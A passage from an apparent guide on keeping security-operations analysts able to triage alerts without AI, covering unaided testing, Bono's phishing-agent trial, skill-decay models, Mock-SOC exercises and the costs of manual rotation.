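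A small team can't replay hundreds of attacks, but it can make exercises from closed tickets by changing names and dates. *Toss If Perishable* (2026) describes an exercise that needs fewer resources, the "Mock-SOC", in which trainees solve an incident from prepared data without using any SOC tools. This suits training in reasoning, but as a test of the standard it omits an important skill, getting the right records out of the SIEM, which analysts who have relied on an agent may no longer remember how to do.

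### Testing with the AI, without it, and the AI alone

The unaided score shows whether the team meets its standard. Two more scores on the same kind of case, one for analysts using the AI and one for the AI alone, show what the AI adds and whether analysts use it well. No analyst should see a case twice, so the team can split its cases into two matched sets. Half the analysts do the first set unaided and the second with the AI, and the other half do the reverse. The AI then works through both sets by itself.

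Comparing scores from different sets of cases is much less informative. Begimher and colleagues compared their agent's results with a human baseline of 85–90% detection and 20–30% false alarms, which corresponds to a d′ between about 1.6 and 2.1. The agent's d′ was about 2.5. But the human figures are rough estimates from daily operations, and those analysts were not tested on the agent's 794 cases.

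*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a fairer comparison, run at Microsoft, which sells the agent tested. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and a third saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some. Each queue contained five malicious emails, one of which the agent wrongly cleared, and 20 harmless ones, one of which it wrongly called malicious.

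Weighting Bono's results by this mix of emails gives the following scores.

| | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 82% | 36% | 1.29 |
| Analysts who saw its verdicts | 81% | 16% | 1.88 |
| The agent alone, with planted errors | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

The analysts who saw the verdicts raised far fewer false alarms but caught no more malicious emails, and the agent alone did better than they did. Gan and Gan provide a way to estimate how much the combination lost. When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. The analysts' squared value of 1.67 and the agent's 6.18 should together give 7.85, or a d′ of about 2.8. The combination's actual squared value was only 3.5.

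Gan and Gan attribute a shortfall of this kind to some mix of overlap between the two sources and deference to the tool. It also arises partly because the agent gave a verdict without a graded score, so analysts couldn't tell a confident verdict from a marginal one.

Deference to the agent clearly played a part. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, against 17% for those working without the agent. Across all the emails the agent got wrong, analysts who saw its verdicts flagged 54% of the malicious ones and 54% of the harmless ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was zero. The group without the agent scored about 1.0 on the same kind of email. These figures are rough because each analyst saw only two such emails, but testing aided analysts only on cases the AI gets right would have hidden the problem.

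Bono instead recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears without an analyst seeing them, because analysts mostly agree with those decisions. This saves a great deal of time, but analysts would then miss every email the agent wrongly clears, whereas they caught about half of them in his trial.

### Confidence, seniority and misleading tests

Testing is expensive, but asking people how well they would do is a poor substitute. In Swimlane's poll, 92% were confident they could spot a bad AI recommendation, but nearly half of Bono's analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the one that mattered most. Seniority is also a poor guide. Analysts with a year or less of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others did. Bono thinks this is probably because juniors spend more of their day checking reported emails.

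A badly designed test can mislead as much as a survey can. The agent got a perfect score on Microsoft's original emails, but only 11 of them were malicious. Microsoft measured a detection rate of around 80% on large samples, and a tool with that rate would catch all 11 by luck about one time in 12. A perfect score also makes d′ infinite, because z has no finite value at 100%. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (attacks caught and missed, harmless cases flagged and cleared) before calculating the rates.

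Reused cases also inflate scores because analysts remember them or hear about them from colleagues. One SOC employee interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) praised an AI system for writing new training questions, since "no one can just memorize old questions". Cases from public training sites could also inflate the AI's score, because they may have been in its training data. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which measures language models against the standard of a junior analyst, takes its cases for deeper investigations from platforms that train junior analysts.

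Announcing the test day causes a subtler problem, because people search differently when they expect to find something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift in reluctance was 1.8 standard deviations, though the true figure may be lower because the biggest shifts came from small studies.

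Triage isn't visual search, and none of these studies compared announced tests with surprise ones. Still, the finding suggests that d′ carries over from a test to live work better than the detection rate does. If the invented team's analysts kept their d′ of 1.54 but flagged only 2% of harmless alerts on an ordinary day, they would catch about 30% of the attacks, half as many as in the test. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, so it is safer to give the answers only at the end of a test.

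One way to avoid a test day that analysts know about in advance is to plant test cases in live work. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which shows screeners fictional but realistic X-ray images among those of real bags (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2018). A SOC with three shifts a day that planted one simulated attack per shift would have 50 results in about 17 days. The analysts would have to work without AI during these tests, or the results would measure the team with its AI. Someone off the shift also has to know which alerts are planted, so that nobody locks a real employee's account in response to one.

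Planted cases are more useful for measuring analysts than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases in mammogram screening did no better than having a second person read the images. Planted cases also test only the kinds of attack someone thought to plant.

Finally, d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among attacks as among harmless cases. When it doesn't, a score from yes-or-no answers can be too high. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with a corrected measure in 11 datasets and found d′ 36% higher on average, with the largest errors for people who flagged least. A team can guard against this by asking analysts to rate how suspicious each case is on a four-point scale, as the 40-email test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* did. These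 ratings give enough information to check the assumption.

### Why a better tool can leave a weaker team

When a team tests below standard, the organisation may have chosen to let the team's skills decline. Gan and Gan show that an organisation can make this choice even if it foresees the loss of skill and pays for every missed error.

The reason is diminishing returns. In Gan and Gan's model, an automated checker and a trained person each supply evidence, and their squared d′ values add. Suppose that people may wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases and that, without special training, they would catch about 13% of errors on their own. A weak checker with a d′ of 1.5 raises this to 47%, and adding one unit of human skill raises it to 59%. With an excellent checker, whose d′ is 4, the team already catches 99.1%, and the same unit of skill raises this to 99.4%, a gain of about a quarter of a percentage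 point. If the checker fails, that unit of skill adds 17 points.

Gan and Gan then simulated an organisation that decides each period how much practice and training to pay for. It loses 15% of its skill each period and spends 20% of periods without its checker. They ran the simulation with three checkers, each of which worked for a long time before it failed.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
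|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose its settings for illustration rather than estimating them from any workplace. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because they prove the direction mathematically for a simplified version with two periods.

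Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors, against 23.0%. Requiring it to catch at least half of all errors at any moment would raise its costs by about 15%. Its managers have no reason to pay this unless a standard obliges them to, which is the main argument for a written standard.

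Organisations that bear only part of the damage from their misses keep even less skill. When the simulated organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it catches 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, down from 50%. A company is in a similar position when its customers bear most of the harm from a data breach.

### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

Letting skills lapse and retraining people only if the AI fails leaves a gap, as Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic. Suppose the standard requires a skill of 1, 10% of skill fades each period, and training begun on the day of the failure first helps four periods later. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 while it waits. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it must start at 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372.

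Under the same assumptions, with a month as the period and skill measured as squared d′, the invented team's target rises from 4.51 to about 6.2. At 10% false alarms, its analysts would have to catch about 89% of attacks on the day the AI failed to still catch 80% in the fourth month. The team needs a smaller reserve if trained people are already due to arrive, if the outage ends sooner, or if doing the work by hand restores skill, as it probably would. For a failure that lasts two days, the analysts only have to meet the standard when it starts. This calculation matters if a supplier withdraws its product, or if an intruder has compromised the tool and the team needs months to replace it.

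A manager can't tell from average uptime which of these cases to prepare for. A tool that fails for an hour every day and one that fails for 15 days in a row once a year are both unavailable about 4% of the time, but only the second leaves the team waiting for training to take effect. In Gan and Gan's model, skill is also more valuable during an interruption when interruptions tend to be long, because a tool that is down today will probably be down tomorrow.

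A team can estimate the quantities in this calculation itself. It can estimate the training delay from the time new analysts take to become competent, and the rate of skill loss from repeated unaided tests, provided it also records how much each person has practised. Estimating the rate of loss would take results from several teams or several years, rather than one pair of tests. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases could distinguish a team far below its target from one that met it, but could not detect the skill lost in a single period.

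### Where the model fits a SOC, and where it doesn't

The central result depends on people and the AI being substitutes, meaning that a better tool makes a person's skill less valuable while the tool is working. In Gan and Gan's model, this always holds if the false-alarm limit is above about 2.3%. Below that, it may not hold when the checker is weak. The invented team's limit is 10%, well above that threshold.

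How a SOC divides work between analysts and AI may matter more. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) assume that human skill matters only when the AI fails. Under that assumption, a more capable AI doesn't by itself make skill less valuable, but a more reliable one does, because the team needs that skill less often. This assumption fits the 800 daily alerts that the invented team's AI closes without human review, while Gan and Gan's fits the 100 that an analyst and the AI both examine. Under either assumption, the manager of a tool that rarely breaks down has little incentive to pay for practice.

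People and AI may also combine in ways that neither model covers. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a simulated SOC in which analysts who recognise 90% of attacks review the system's alerts. With enough analysts to review every alert, overall judgement improved and false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks. A team can test how its own analysts and AI work together. If the AI helps skilled analysts more than weak ones, AI and skill are complements, and the predicted loss of skill may not happen.

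Gan and Gan's model fits security worst where it assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works, because an attacker who knows the AI is down will choose that moment. A fixed minimum standard handles part of this, since the team must meet it every day of the year, however likely an outage is. But the attacker can also pick a method the standard doesn't mention, try many times, or trigger more alerts than people can read. The model also covers a failure only from when the team notices it, so it misses a tool that is quietly wrong until someone scores the AI again on new cases.

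Nobody has yet tested the whole sequence in which a better tool reduces practice and less practice weakens unaided detection. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from medicine and aviation doesn't isolate this cause, and propose introducing a tool to different teams in random order while repeatedly testing them without it. They also note that a good training programme might cancel the effect, so the model is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast for any particular team.

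### What can stand in for human skill

Relying on analysts is only one way to keep catching attacks when the AI fails. Gan and Gan suggest several others, and where one of them works in time, the team can set a lower standard for its analysts.

A second tool is the most direct substitute. Suppose the invented team keeps a simple set of detection rules with a d′ of 1.5 by itself. The square of that is 2.25, which leaves 2.26 of the required 4.51 for the analysts. They would need a d′ of only about 1.50, so their test score of 1.54 would just be enough. This works only if the two tools are independent. A backup built on the same language model would probably share the AI's faults, such as the tendency Tsegai and colleagues found to dismiss attacks when a search returns nothing. Two tools that read the same logs will both fail if an intruder tampers with the logs. Analysts may also defer to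 the backup as they did to the original.

The team can also delay decisions when the company controls the timing. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details or a request for new access rights can wait until someone has checked it properly. Delay helps little with an alert about an intruder who is already inside, because it gives the intruder more time.

The company can go further and suspend a service. If nobody can check logins from abroad, for example, it can block them until the AI is working again. That would cut off the person in Lisbon without affecting the clerk in Manchester, but it would also lock out staff who really are abroad. The decision therefore needs an owner and a limit on how long the block may last, both agreed before the outage.

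Outside help, such as a contract with a firm that monitors other companies' networks, can supply skilled people quickly. But unlike the analysts who recognised the students' tunnels, they will not know which odd events are normal on this network. The firm may also use the same AI product as the team, or all its clients may need help on the same day. The team should time how long the outsiders take to start making sound decisions, because until then it can rely only on its own analysts.

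## Running exercises without AI

A team that tests below its standard needs practice, and live alerts can't provide all of it. In an exercise without AI, the organiser can include an attack whenever the lesson needs one and show the analysts afterwards what they missed.

### The Mock-SOC

*Toss If Perishable* describes the Mock-SOC that Hahn, Cherry and colleagues ran at the University of South Florida. They first talked to staff at a commercial SOC, who had noticed that analysts forget a security product's features once they stop using it, but still know how to approach an incident and connect the evidence. The researchers call this investigative ability "non-perishable" and designed the Mock-SOC to train it separately from any tool.

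Researchers built a small company network of 15 virtual computers, attacked it in two ways and kept the records. In the first scenario, the attacker tricked staff with phishing messages, forged a login pass that the network accepted, and opened files that the stolen account had no right to see. In the second, the attacker broke into the company's web shop through a flaw in its logging software, sent phishing emails from the company's own mail server and finally locked staff out with ransomware. The researchers cut each type of record to at most five fields so that trainees could read it without SOC tools.

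A session lasted three to four hours and had five or six students. It opened with a 20- to 30-minute lecture on the concepts involved. Each student then received a ticket describing the suspected attack, a diagram of the network, and a list of staff with the machines and files each could use. They had to ask for everything else. In the first scenario, a researcher asked why the student wanted a record and then handed it over if it existed. After an hour and a half (two hours in the second scenario), the students wrote a report. The researchers then walked them through a solution and led a half-hour discussion.

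Hahn and colleagues chose the students from more than 60 applicants, favouring those with some security experience. They count 25 trainees over five sessions and documented 20 hours of observation. The first scenario had 16 trainees and the second had nine, but four students took part in both, so there were probably 21 different people.

In the first scenario, seven of the 16 students understood the full extent of the incident. Some of the others got no further than the phishing link. The researchers dropped this score for the second scenario because it would have marked everybody as incomplete. In that scenario, the students concentrated on the logs from the web shop and the mail server. Only two of nine asked which programs and services were running on the machines, and three asked for the folder where the attacker had left a copy of the password database. Hahn and colleagues concluded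 that the hardest part was working out the sequence of events.

Students said they learned more by having to ask for records, and one who had already worked in a SOC said that earlier training came with everything prepackaged. Students also learned by overhearing each other's conversations with the researchers. That largely stopped in the second scenario, when the researchers moved the requests to a ticketing system. Students who had done the first scenario found the amount of data in the second manageable, while newcomers felt overwhelmed.

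Several of the obstacles came from the students' assumptions. Some didn't search the web, although the researchers allowed it, because the session felt like an exam. Another avoided using what the lecture had covered because it felt like cheating, and others did say the lecture had made the attack obvious. Some couldn't confirm their suspicions because they didn't know about VirusTotal, a website that checks files and links against many security products. Most had little idea how to write up an investigation. A new approach to reporting in the second scenario made little difference, and Hahn and colleagues now recommend a template and a short lesson.

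They also report that the students' skills improved, but the study can't establish this. It had no comparison group, so the lecture alone might explain any gain, and it did not test the students again later. None of them were recruited as working analysts, and the study does not cover AI. A professional who has spent a year approving an agent's verdicts may need different training from a student meeting these attacks for the first time.

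The idea that investigative skill doesn't perish is also doubtful. It comes from conversations with practitioners, and the research on pilots suggests the opposite. Casner's pilots remembered how to tune a radio beacon but lost track of where they were. A manager who takes the idea literally might conclude that experienced analysts don't need exercises, when they may need them most for this kind of reasoning.

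### Building an exercise for working analysts

The organiser first chooses one skill, preferably one that tests have shown to be weak. Suppose the invented team's analysts tend to close an alert when a search finds nothing, a mistake Tsegai and colleagues also found in AI agents. The exercise could use the finance clerk's two logins, with the later activity stored under a different form of the username. An analyst who searches only for the usual form will find nothing, and the skill to practise is asking why before closing the alert.

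Knowing what else the case requires makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026), a study of training for new analysts, describes a commercial SOC that divides the knowledge it teaches into four parts: the SOC's own investigation procedure, its SIEM, the particular attack, and investigation in general. If the clerk's case also depends on a SIEM feature that half the team has never used, you can't tell from a wrong answer which kind of knowledge was missing.

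**Preparing the data.** Once the organiser has picked a closed ticket to disguise, they copy the logs from the hours around it and store the copy where it can't be changed. They then write the solution as a timeline, with the record that proves each step. A colleague should work through the case first, because the organiser may have relied on something that isn't in the data. The exercise also needs harmless versions of the same alert, such as one where the Lisbon address really is the company's gateway, so that analysts don't learn to expect an attack in every exercise.

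How much to trim the data depends on the skill being practised. Trimmed records, like those in the Mock-SOC, let analysts focus on reasoning. The SOC in T1GER gives trainees the SIEM they will use at work, loaded with two days of real traffic, including about 300,000 security events and 150 million network logs. Analysts who have let an agent write their searches need practice with full data too. A team could use trimmed records in the first session and have analysts search for the evidence themselves in the next.

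**Deciding which tools stay.** Analysts should keep the tools the team's standard allows, along with written procedures and web search. The organiser should read the full list aloud at the start, because some of the Mock-SOC students avoided tools that nobody had forbidden. Some AI is easy to overlook when removing the triage agent. The SIEM may have an assistant that writes queries, and a search engine may put a generated answer above its results.

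**Withholding the AI.** Asking people not to use AI may not be enough. In the first pilot of an experiment on programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway. With stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording so they could check that people complied. Those programmers were strangers working online for a flat fee, and colleagues in a room may behave better, but disabling participants' AI accounts for the session is still the safest course. Screen recordings are also useful because analysts can watch them in the debrief, but the organiser should explain the recording beforehand.

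**Setting time and roles.** One person can run the session and release records while another notes what each analyst asks for and when. Before releasing a record, the person running the session should ask what the analyst expects to find in it. This question should be open, because one like "Have you checked the other username?" would give the answer away. Participants must be off shift so that real alerts don't interrupt the exercise.

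Before the debrief, each analyst writes down their verdict, the records that support it, the explanation they rejected and anything they couldn't establish. A one-page form is enough. The written record stops people from wrongly believing, once they have heard the answer, that they suspected it all along.

**Debriefing.** The organiser goes through the timeline and asks each analyst where their investigation diverged from it. In the clerk's case, the useful point to discuss is the search that returned no results. Some analysts will have stopped there, and those who tried a second search can explain why. The analysts then need a second, shorter case that tests the same skill in a different setting, so that they practise what they learned.

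The exercise takes little of the team's time. If the invented team's 15 analysts attend in three groups of five for four hours, with two people running each session, the analysts spend 60 hours and the organisers 24. I guess that preparing the case takes another 20 hours, which brings the total to 104 hours, or about 1.6% of the team's time in a quarter. The Mock-SOC had about as many researchers as students in the room, partly because the researchers were collecting data. Matching that ratio would bring the total to 140 hours.

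### Choosing a format

Reworking a past case is one of several ways to practise, and they train different things.

| Format | What participants do | What it trains best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Talk or write their way through an incident as news arrives | Deciding, communicating and knowing who to call | Staff time and people to play other departments |
| Capture-the-flag contest | Solve separate technical puzzles for points | Particular techniques, such as decoding a malicious script | Low with ready-made puzzles, high for new ones |
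| Cyber range | Investigate or fight an attack in a copy of a real network | Using the tools, and co-ordinating a response | Building and maintaining the network |
| Replay of a past incident | Work through stored records of a real case | Investigation, with evidence typical of the organisation | Preparing the records and removing personal details |

Tabletop exercises involve little investigation. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) describes exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia in which 76 learners in 23 teams worked through up to 18 milestones and emailed the people affected, whom the organisers simulated. About 80% of the completed milestones involved email, and the rest were mostly simple tasks such as blocking an address. Such exercises are good practice for deciding whether to lock a clerk's account and for telling her manager, but they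 don't test whether an analyst can find her logins.

*EduSOC* (2026) describes a 90-minute session that combined these formats. Small groups of students investigated simulated alerts and communicated with operational teams. The researchers measured 50 students' knowledge and confidence before and after the session but had no comparison group, so any gain could partly reflect seeing the questions twice.

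Replaying past cases is the best first choice for a team whose main worry is triage without AI. It is cheaper than a range if the SOC already stores its logs, and it uses the kinds of records analysts would have to read in an outage. Contests are better as an occasional supplement for people who need a particular technique. A range is worth its cost mainly when analysts must practise actions that would be dangerous on the real network, such as cutting off a server during an attack.

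### What controlled studies add

Few researchers have compared security training with a proper alternative. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) found that controlled experiments were rare among studies of new security tools, frameworks and training platforms.

T1GER is an exception. Glas and colleagues randomly assigned 144 university students to one of two versions of an exercise, the original of which their partner SOC had used to train about 30 junior analysts. Both groups had 90 minutes to investigate the same alert in the same SIEM. In the original version, students could ask a senior analyst for help and learned at the end which answers were right. In the new version, students lost points for using built-in hints, saw an explanation of each answer immediately and had a leaderboard. *Complex yet attainable* (Glas, Messmann and Pernul,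 2024) had proposed the design principles for cyber range exercises that these changes drew on.

Students using the new version were more motivated and found the work less mentally demanding, both by about half a standard deviation. They finished faster and scored about the same on knowledge. A SOC can probably save its senior analysts' time by writing explanations into the exercise. But everybody did the exercise, so the trial can't show that it beats no exercise. The students also took the test straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. The sample was smaller than planned, so the trial could have missed a small difference in knowledge.

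Shen and Tamkin provide the best evidence on whether practising without AI builds more skill than practising with it. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took, without AI, a 27-point quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

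The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations that would arise by chance about one time in 100. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers working without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three against one, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught them how the library works.

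They watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
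| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check the code or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the top rows may simply contain better or more curious programmers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI does no harm if people keep thinking.

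Two other papers offer similar evidence. In one experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. Those who used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to improve less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) draws on a range of controlled experiments in which AI improved people's performance during a task, but their later ability without it was unchanged or lower. These effects varied greatly with how people used AI.

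Shen and Tamkin's evidence applies better to junior analysts than to experienced ones, because they measured how people learn something new in about an hour and tested them immediately. An experienced analyst already has the skill, and might lose it slowly or regain it quickly. The result supports teaching newcomers to triage by hand first, just as new pilots first learn to fly manually.

Medicine has the strongest evidence that exercises work. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 14 studies with 633 trainees. In deliberate practice, a person repeats a well-defined task at the right level of difficulty, with reliable measurement and feedback, until they reach a set standard, however long that takes. All 14 studies favoured simulation with deliberate practice, ten in comparison with ordinary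 clinical training and four in comparison with the same trainees' earlier performance.

The pooled effect was 0.71, but this is a correlation and can't be compared directly with Shen and Tamkin's 0.738. On their scale it would be about 2, which is very large, partly because many of the trainees practised a procedure until they passed and were then assessed on the same procedure. Only six of the studies were randomised trials. The procedures were also largely physical, such as inserting a catheter or stitching through a keyhole incision. McGaghie and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method suits judgement under pressure, decision-making or awareness of a changing situation, which make up much of an analyst's work.

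A SOC can still borrow the idea of practising to a standard. An analyst who misses the empty search in the clerk's case would keep getting cases that depend on the same point until she handles two in a row correctly. Most exercises instead give everyone the same case and the same amount of time.

Security teams can also borrow a better way to judge exercises from medical training. In *Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia*, Udani, Macario and colleagues (2014) gave 21 trainee anaesthetists the same basic course, randomly chose about half for extra practice with expert feedback, and then assessed every trainee on their next three real patients. The closest equivalent in a SOC would be to plant test cases in analysts' live work some weeks after an exercise and see how they handle them. None of the studies of security exercises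 described here did this.

Udani and colleagues credit the extra practice with better performance. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning…”*, replied that a group given more teaching will unsurprisingly do better than one given less, and that comparing two kinds of practice would be more informative. Likewise, if half the invented SOC team does a four-hour exercise, the other half should spend four hours on other training. Otherwise the result will show only that training is better than no training.

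More simulation isn't always better either. The review *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* includes three studies that compared more simulation with less across whole courses. Two found similar results, and one found an advantage for more simulation. A SOC should therefore hesitate before replacing live work with exercises.

### The objection that this is yesterday's job

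Some analysts will object that exercises without AI train them for work they no longer do. In *The Augmented Analyst* (SANS, 2026), Hubbard expects analysts to become generalists who review and approve the output of several AI agents. If that is the job, analysts might do better to spend an afternoon learning to supervise agents than triaging by hand.

The objection is strongest for the clerical parts of triage, such as copying values between browser tabs, which analysts have little reason to practise. An exercise on trimmed records leaves out most of this work. Analysts need to be able to run the searches in an outage, but once they can, more practice will add little.

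The usual reply is that exercises build the judgement needed to supervise AI. Hubbard himself advises analysts to keep their deep technical skills sharp because they will have to verify things the AI got wrong. He teaches a SANS course for SOC analysts, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Shen and Tamkin's results give the conclusion some independent support, since the programmers who had worked without AI had their largest lead in finding errors.

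A manager also can't tell from finished work who still has that judgement. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. The study linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same output with very different skill if one uses AI to replace practice and the other uses it to support practice. The data are consistent with the supervised contests admitting those who had really learned. This is an observational study of elite competitors, but the same problem arises with tickets, where an AI agent may have written most of the text.

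Unaided practice has not been shown to make people better at supervising AI. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, but not whether they could judge an AI's work under pressure to accept it. Bono's analysts often followed wrong verdicts, though some of them may well have been able to judge the email correctly alone. A fair test would give half a team unaided exercises and the other half the same hours of practice in checking an agent's verdicts, then test everyone both with an AI that is sometimes wrong and without any AI. Until someone runs that test, the case for unaided exercises is strongest for outages, where analysts will have to do the same work they practised, and practice in challenging AI verdicts deserves separate sessions.

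### How exercises go wrong

Exercises often teach people to solve exercises rather than handle real alerts. In a capture-the-flag contest, participants know there is an answer worth points, so they keep digging until they find it. In triage, most alerts lead nowhere, and much of the skill is knowing when to stop. Someone who wins contests may therefore spend an hour on a harmless tunnelling alert. Familiar scenarios cause a similar problem, as in the pilots' practice with instrument failures. Organisers can address both problems by making many of the cases harmless and varying the attacks. They can then check a few weeks later whether analysts do better on a case they haven't seen.

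Many exercises also give too little feedback. *Simulation in Healthcare Education AMEE Guide No. 82* (2015), written for medical teachers, calls feedback critical to learning and advises fitting it to each learner's needs. Making help available on request doesn't solve this. Senior staff at the SOC in T1GER noticed that some trainees didn't consult the trainer even when they needed to. The debrief comes last, so it is easy to cut when a session overruns. An organiser should end the investigation at a fixed time, even if nobody has solved the case, so that the debrief always happens.

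Finally, the same few enthusiasts may turn up every time. Help Net Security's *A look inside 1,000 cyber range events* covers a report based on data from a company that runs such events. Repeat participants improved by more than 120% and solved nearly twice as many challenges as first-timers. Practice may explain this, but people who do well are also more likely to come back, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from practice.

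For a SOC, the bigger problem is that some analysts don't attend. Suppose the same five of the invented team's 15 analysts attend every exercise, and the rota assigns three people to each shift at random. About one shift in four (26%) would then have nobody who had practised. The five regulars might make the team's average score look healthy, but an outage on one of those shifts would leave the work to people who had not done it by hand for months. Attendance therefore has to be part of the rota, as it was for nearly all the airline pilots whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested, and the analysts who most want to skip a session are probably the ones to schedule first.

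## Rotating analysts through manual work

Prepared cases can teach analysts how to investigate, but not what is normal on their network this month. Analysts learn that through manual rotation, in which they take scheduled turns handling live alerts without AI tools.

### Four ways to organise it

The table shows how the invented team could run each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who does it | Which cases | How feedback arrives |
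|---|---|---|---|
| Manual shift | Every analyst, one shift a month | A random draw from all 900 daily alerts | The analyst compares her verdicts with the AI's at the end of the shift |
| Blind sample | Every analyst, a few alerts each shift | A random share of the alerts the AI closed, mixed with some it passed on | The AI's verdict appears after the analyst records hers |
| Rotation between roles | Senior analysts and engineers, one week a quarter | Whatever arrives that week | A colleague who works the queue every day reviews the week's decisions |
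| Manual triage for new staff | Juniors, for their first few months | Common alert types first, then stranger ones | A senior analyst checks closed alerts |

On a manual shift, one of the three analysts on duty works without the AI for eight hours and gets through about 32 alerts. If all 15 analysts do this once a month, the team spends 120 hours, or 5.6% of its time. The AI should keep running in the background. If it classes one of the analyst's alerts as an attack, a colleague can take over at once, so the manual shift doesn't give an intruder more time.

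In a blind sample, the analyst judges an alert without seeing the verdict the AI has already given. If the sample contains only alerts that the AI closed, analysts know it called them all harmless. Mixing in ten of the 100 alerts that the AI passes to analysts each day would make its verdict on each one harder to guess. This would add little work, because analysts have to triage those ten anyway.

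Feedback is weak in both arrangements. A second analyst can settle disagreements between the first analyst and the AI, but when the first analyst and the AI both call an alert harmless, nobody finds out whether they were wrong.

Rotating people between roles mainly keeps them up to date. An engineer who writes detection rules and spends a week on the queue will learn which of her rules frustrate analysts. If the queue shows the AI's verdicts, though, she will get no practice in unaided triage, so the team has to hide them that week for the rotation to count as manual practice.

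New staff need the most feedback. If a junior analyst triages 32 alerts a day and a senior analyst spends five minutes checking each one, the checking takes 2 hours 40 minutes. Few teams can keep that up for months. The senior analyst could check every alert for the first fortnight and then one in four, which would take 40 minutes a day.

### What a 5% sample costs and finds

A blind sample of 5% of the 800 alerts the AI closes each day is 40 alerts, which take 10 hours. That is about 14% of the team's 72 analyst-hours, or nearly five hours a week for each analyst. If analysts wrongly escalate four of the 40, and each false alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the total rises to 12 hours a day. That is about a quarter of the 47 hours the team has left after triaging the alerts the AI escalates.

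In return, analysts see very few attacks. Suppose that one closed alert in 1,000 hides one.

| Share of closed alerts sampled | Alerts a day | Triage hours a day | Share of team's time | Alerts per analyst per week | Average wait for a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 3% | 4 | 125 days |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 6% | 7 | 63 days |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 14% | 19 | 25 days |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 28% | 37 | 13 days |

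With a 5% sample, the whole team sees an attack about every three and a half weeks, and each analyst sees one about once a year. Someone who closed every alert in the sample without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. The sample gives analysts good practice in recognising harmless activity but almost none in detecting attacks.

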